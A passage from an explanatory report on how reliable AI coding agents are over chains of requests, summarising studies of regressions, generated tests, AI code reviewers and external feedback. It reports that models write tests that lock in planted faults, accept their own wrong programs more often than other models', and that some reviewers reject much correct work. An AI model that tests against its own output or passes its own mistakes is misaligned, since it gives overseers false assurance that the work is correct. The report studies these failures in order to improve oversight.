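| The agent's code after a warning and a failed repair | 22.7% | 28.2% | 25.0% |

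The first two rows exaggerate the damage, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. The third row corrects for this by using the same requests on sound code. The remaining differences are 9 points for Fable, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi. Fable's could be due to chance, while the other two are clearly above zero.

Agent-written code is therefore a good base for further work unless it contains a mistake. A check helps by revealing the mistake while the agent can still repair it. The last two rows fit this explanation, since the next request rarely failed after a successful repair. They are weaker evidence than the third row because the repaired mistakes may have been in easier projects.

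Nearly half of the first failures in a chain were regressions, usually in something the agent had built for an earlier request. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (Python functions that wrap other functions) that it had written for request 8. It searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators had only just been added and concluded that it could redesign them. The redesign broke two of request 8's tests.

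The new conversation had neither the old specification nor the old tests. When Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. A pipeline could get some of this benefit by saving its specifications and tests with the code, provided both are correct.

### Tests that agree with the code

The agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall, at 8.3 percent compared with 8.6 percent.

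An agent's tests can repeat a misreading, as the shop's tests did. The agent can also take the expected answers from the program it has just written. If a function should return 10 but returns 12, a model that runs it before writing a test may record 12 as the right answer.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults, such as a reversed comparison, in 145 real changes to three Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for the changed lines, using the code from before the change and the faulty new version. If the test failed, the model could revise it up to six times.

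The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code. The shares below are the ranges across the three projects.

| Effect of the test | Faulty code | Correct code | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault | passes | fails | 8–17% |
| Reveals the fault | fails | passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Can't tell the two apart | passes | passes | 41–70% |
| Doesn't work | fails | fails | 16–37% |

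In one SciPy example, a function should use a default when the caller supplies no optimizer. The planted fault reversed that check, so an ordinary call raised an error. Haiku wrote a test that expected the error. The test passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed the function.

Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. This makes the problem worse, because a test that reveals a fault must fail on that code and is therefore discarded. Charoosaei and colleagues found some fault-revealing tests only because they also kept the model's last failed attempts.

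The researchers also applied the same faults to later versions of each project, and 83 to 91 percent of the fault-enforcing tests still passed with their fault present at the end of the period studied. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. In a chain of requests, a later agent that found such a test might take the error for intended behaviour. If it fixed the function anyway, it might undo the fix when the test failed.

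The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier coder. Haiku also had no specification, while the coder in a pipeline usually has one. But an earlier experiment that Charoosaei and colleagues cite found an effect in the same direction. Generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25 percent to about 14 percent.

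Writing tests from the specification alone avoids copying the code's behaviour. But when four models in BOBA-Bench did this, the developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56 percent of their test suites. The suites rejected 13 to 84 percent of wrong programs, though each model had wrong programs from only 7 to 20 projects.

### Ten models as reviewers

A second agent might notice what the first one missed. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong programs by each of the ten models and paired each program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. This gave 2,180 programs, and each model reviewed all of them. The reviewers weren't told which model had written the code. They could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting a program.

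Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. The table gives some of the results.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
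| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Youden's J combines the two error rates into one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}.$$

J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a reviewer whose verdict doesn't depend on whether the code is correct, however strict it is. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected about 60 of every 100 wrong programs, but also about 58 of every 100 correct ones. Its J is 1 − 0.404 (the share of wrong programs it accepted) − 0.584 (the share of correct programs it rejected), or about 0.01, which is barely better than rejecting 59 percent of programs at random.

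Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, with a J of 0.15, but even its verdicts would change little in practice. If it reviewed 1,000 submissions, 86 of them wrong (about the rate of new failures in the chains), then at the rates in the table it would catch 20 of the wrong ones and accept 66. It would also reject 71 correct ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections would be mistakes. Its review would reduce the share of wrong code only from 8.6 percent of all submissions to 7.3 percent of accepted ones.

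The reviewers' own test suites ran and exercised the code in 94 to 98 percent of reviews, but only 2 to 13 percent of the suites failed the wrong program and passed the correct program paired with it.

Some models also accepted their own wrong programs more often than other models', even when the author's name was hidden. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong programs and 37 to 52 percent of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own and 75 percent of other models'. This is direct evidence from code review for the concern that a model tends to miss its own kind of mistake.

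The test was hard. Every wrong program came from an agent that had considered it finished, so the obvious bugs were mostly gone. Some programs had broken an earlier feature, which is difficult to spot without that feature's specification. And if some hidden tests were stricter than the specifications, a reviewer that accepted the code may have been right according to the specification it had. These problems could explain some of the lenient models' false acceptances, but they don't explain why the strict models rejected so much correct code.

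### Finding a bug and judging a program

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a much more favourable result in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. In their benchmark, CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 named 71.9 percent of known bugs among its top five findings, whereas it accepted 88.9 percent of the wrong programs in BOBA-Bench.

CRBugBench has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, and each task is built around a bug that people had confirmed. The model being tested reads the change and lists its findings, starting with the most serious. Three other models then vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change went into the project, and Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of these bugs. In the other half, somebody discovered the bug later, and Opus 5 found 64.2 percent.

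Every change in the benchmark contains a bug, and the scoring doesn't penalize extra findings. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per change. A reviewer could write five findings about every change it reads and name the real bug in 72 of 100 faulty ones. Its list would help a developer who had time to go through it, but a harness that rejected any change with a finding would also reject every correct change, so the reviewer's J would be 0.

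To give a verdict, a reviewer has to decide whether the suspected problems are serious enough to stop the change. CRBugBench doesn't test that decision, so nobody can calculate a false rejection rate or a J from it. Opus 5 named the bug in its first finding in about 42 percent of tasks.

The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of faults. People had noticed all the bugs in CRBugBench, whereas the wrong programs in BOBA-Bench had already got past an agent that was trying to make them work. The difference between listing and judging therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two results.

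CRBugBench shows that AI reviewers are getting better at finding bugs. Opus 4.6, released in February, found 47.7 percent of the benchmark's bugs. Opus 5's reviews and people's original reviews would together have caught 82.1 percent, more than Opus 5 caught alone. The models scored up to 25.5 percent lower on 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, partly because more of the bugs there could be found only with knowledge from outside the code change.

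Adding other models brought little benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6 percent of the bugs from the first half of the benchmark and 49.0 percent from the second. Combining three of its own reviews raised these rates to 68.0 and 53.6 percent, while combining reviews by three different models gave 66.8 and 52.8 percent. Either arrangement cost more than three times as much as one review.

Yang and colleagues found that retrieval was rarely the problem. Reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but named the bug in only 56.2 percent. Some accepted a change's comments and description as accurate. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the change's description both stated the intended behaviour. Every model approved the change, although the code didn't behave that way. In another task, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct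 code and checked the rest of the file against it.

### One message from outside

If neither the agent nor a reviewing model can reliably find the mistake, information about it has to come from another source. Cuadron and Gupta tested how little information the agent needs. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request.

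Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points, and for seven of the ten models it was too large to attribute to chance. Agents repaired 28 to 60 percent of newly failing tests during the next request when they received the message, compared with 8 to 30 percent without it. Starting a fresh conversation on the same code without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the information in the message.

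The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, because an agent may change working code when its only information is that something is wrong. The extra work added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

Telling the agents repeatedly that their code was wrong had limited value. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30 percent of their misses after one message and 54 to 59 percent after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as sending three messages without that detail. An agent that receives "late deliveries fail" instead of "wrong" can check the relevant code rather than everything it wrote.

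The message came from the developers' hidden tests, so it was as reliable as those tests. Few teams have such tests for a new feature, but a user can often see that something doesn't work. Cuadron and Gupta recommend trying each feature before asking for the next one. For example, the shop's owner could enter a late delivery into the returns page before an agent builds refunds that depend on it.

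Such a person can occasionally reject correct work without doing much harm. In a further test with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the researchers rejected some correct submissions at random, and about 98 percent of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of checking. But the simulated supervisor still reported every real miss, whereas GPT-6 Astra as a reviewer would let through about 40 percent of them and reject more than half of the correct work.
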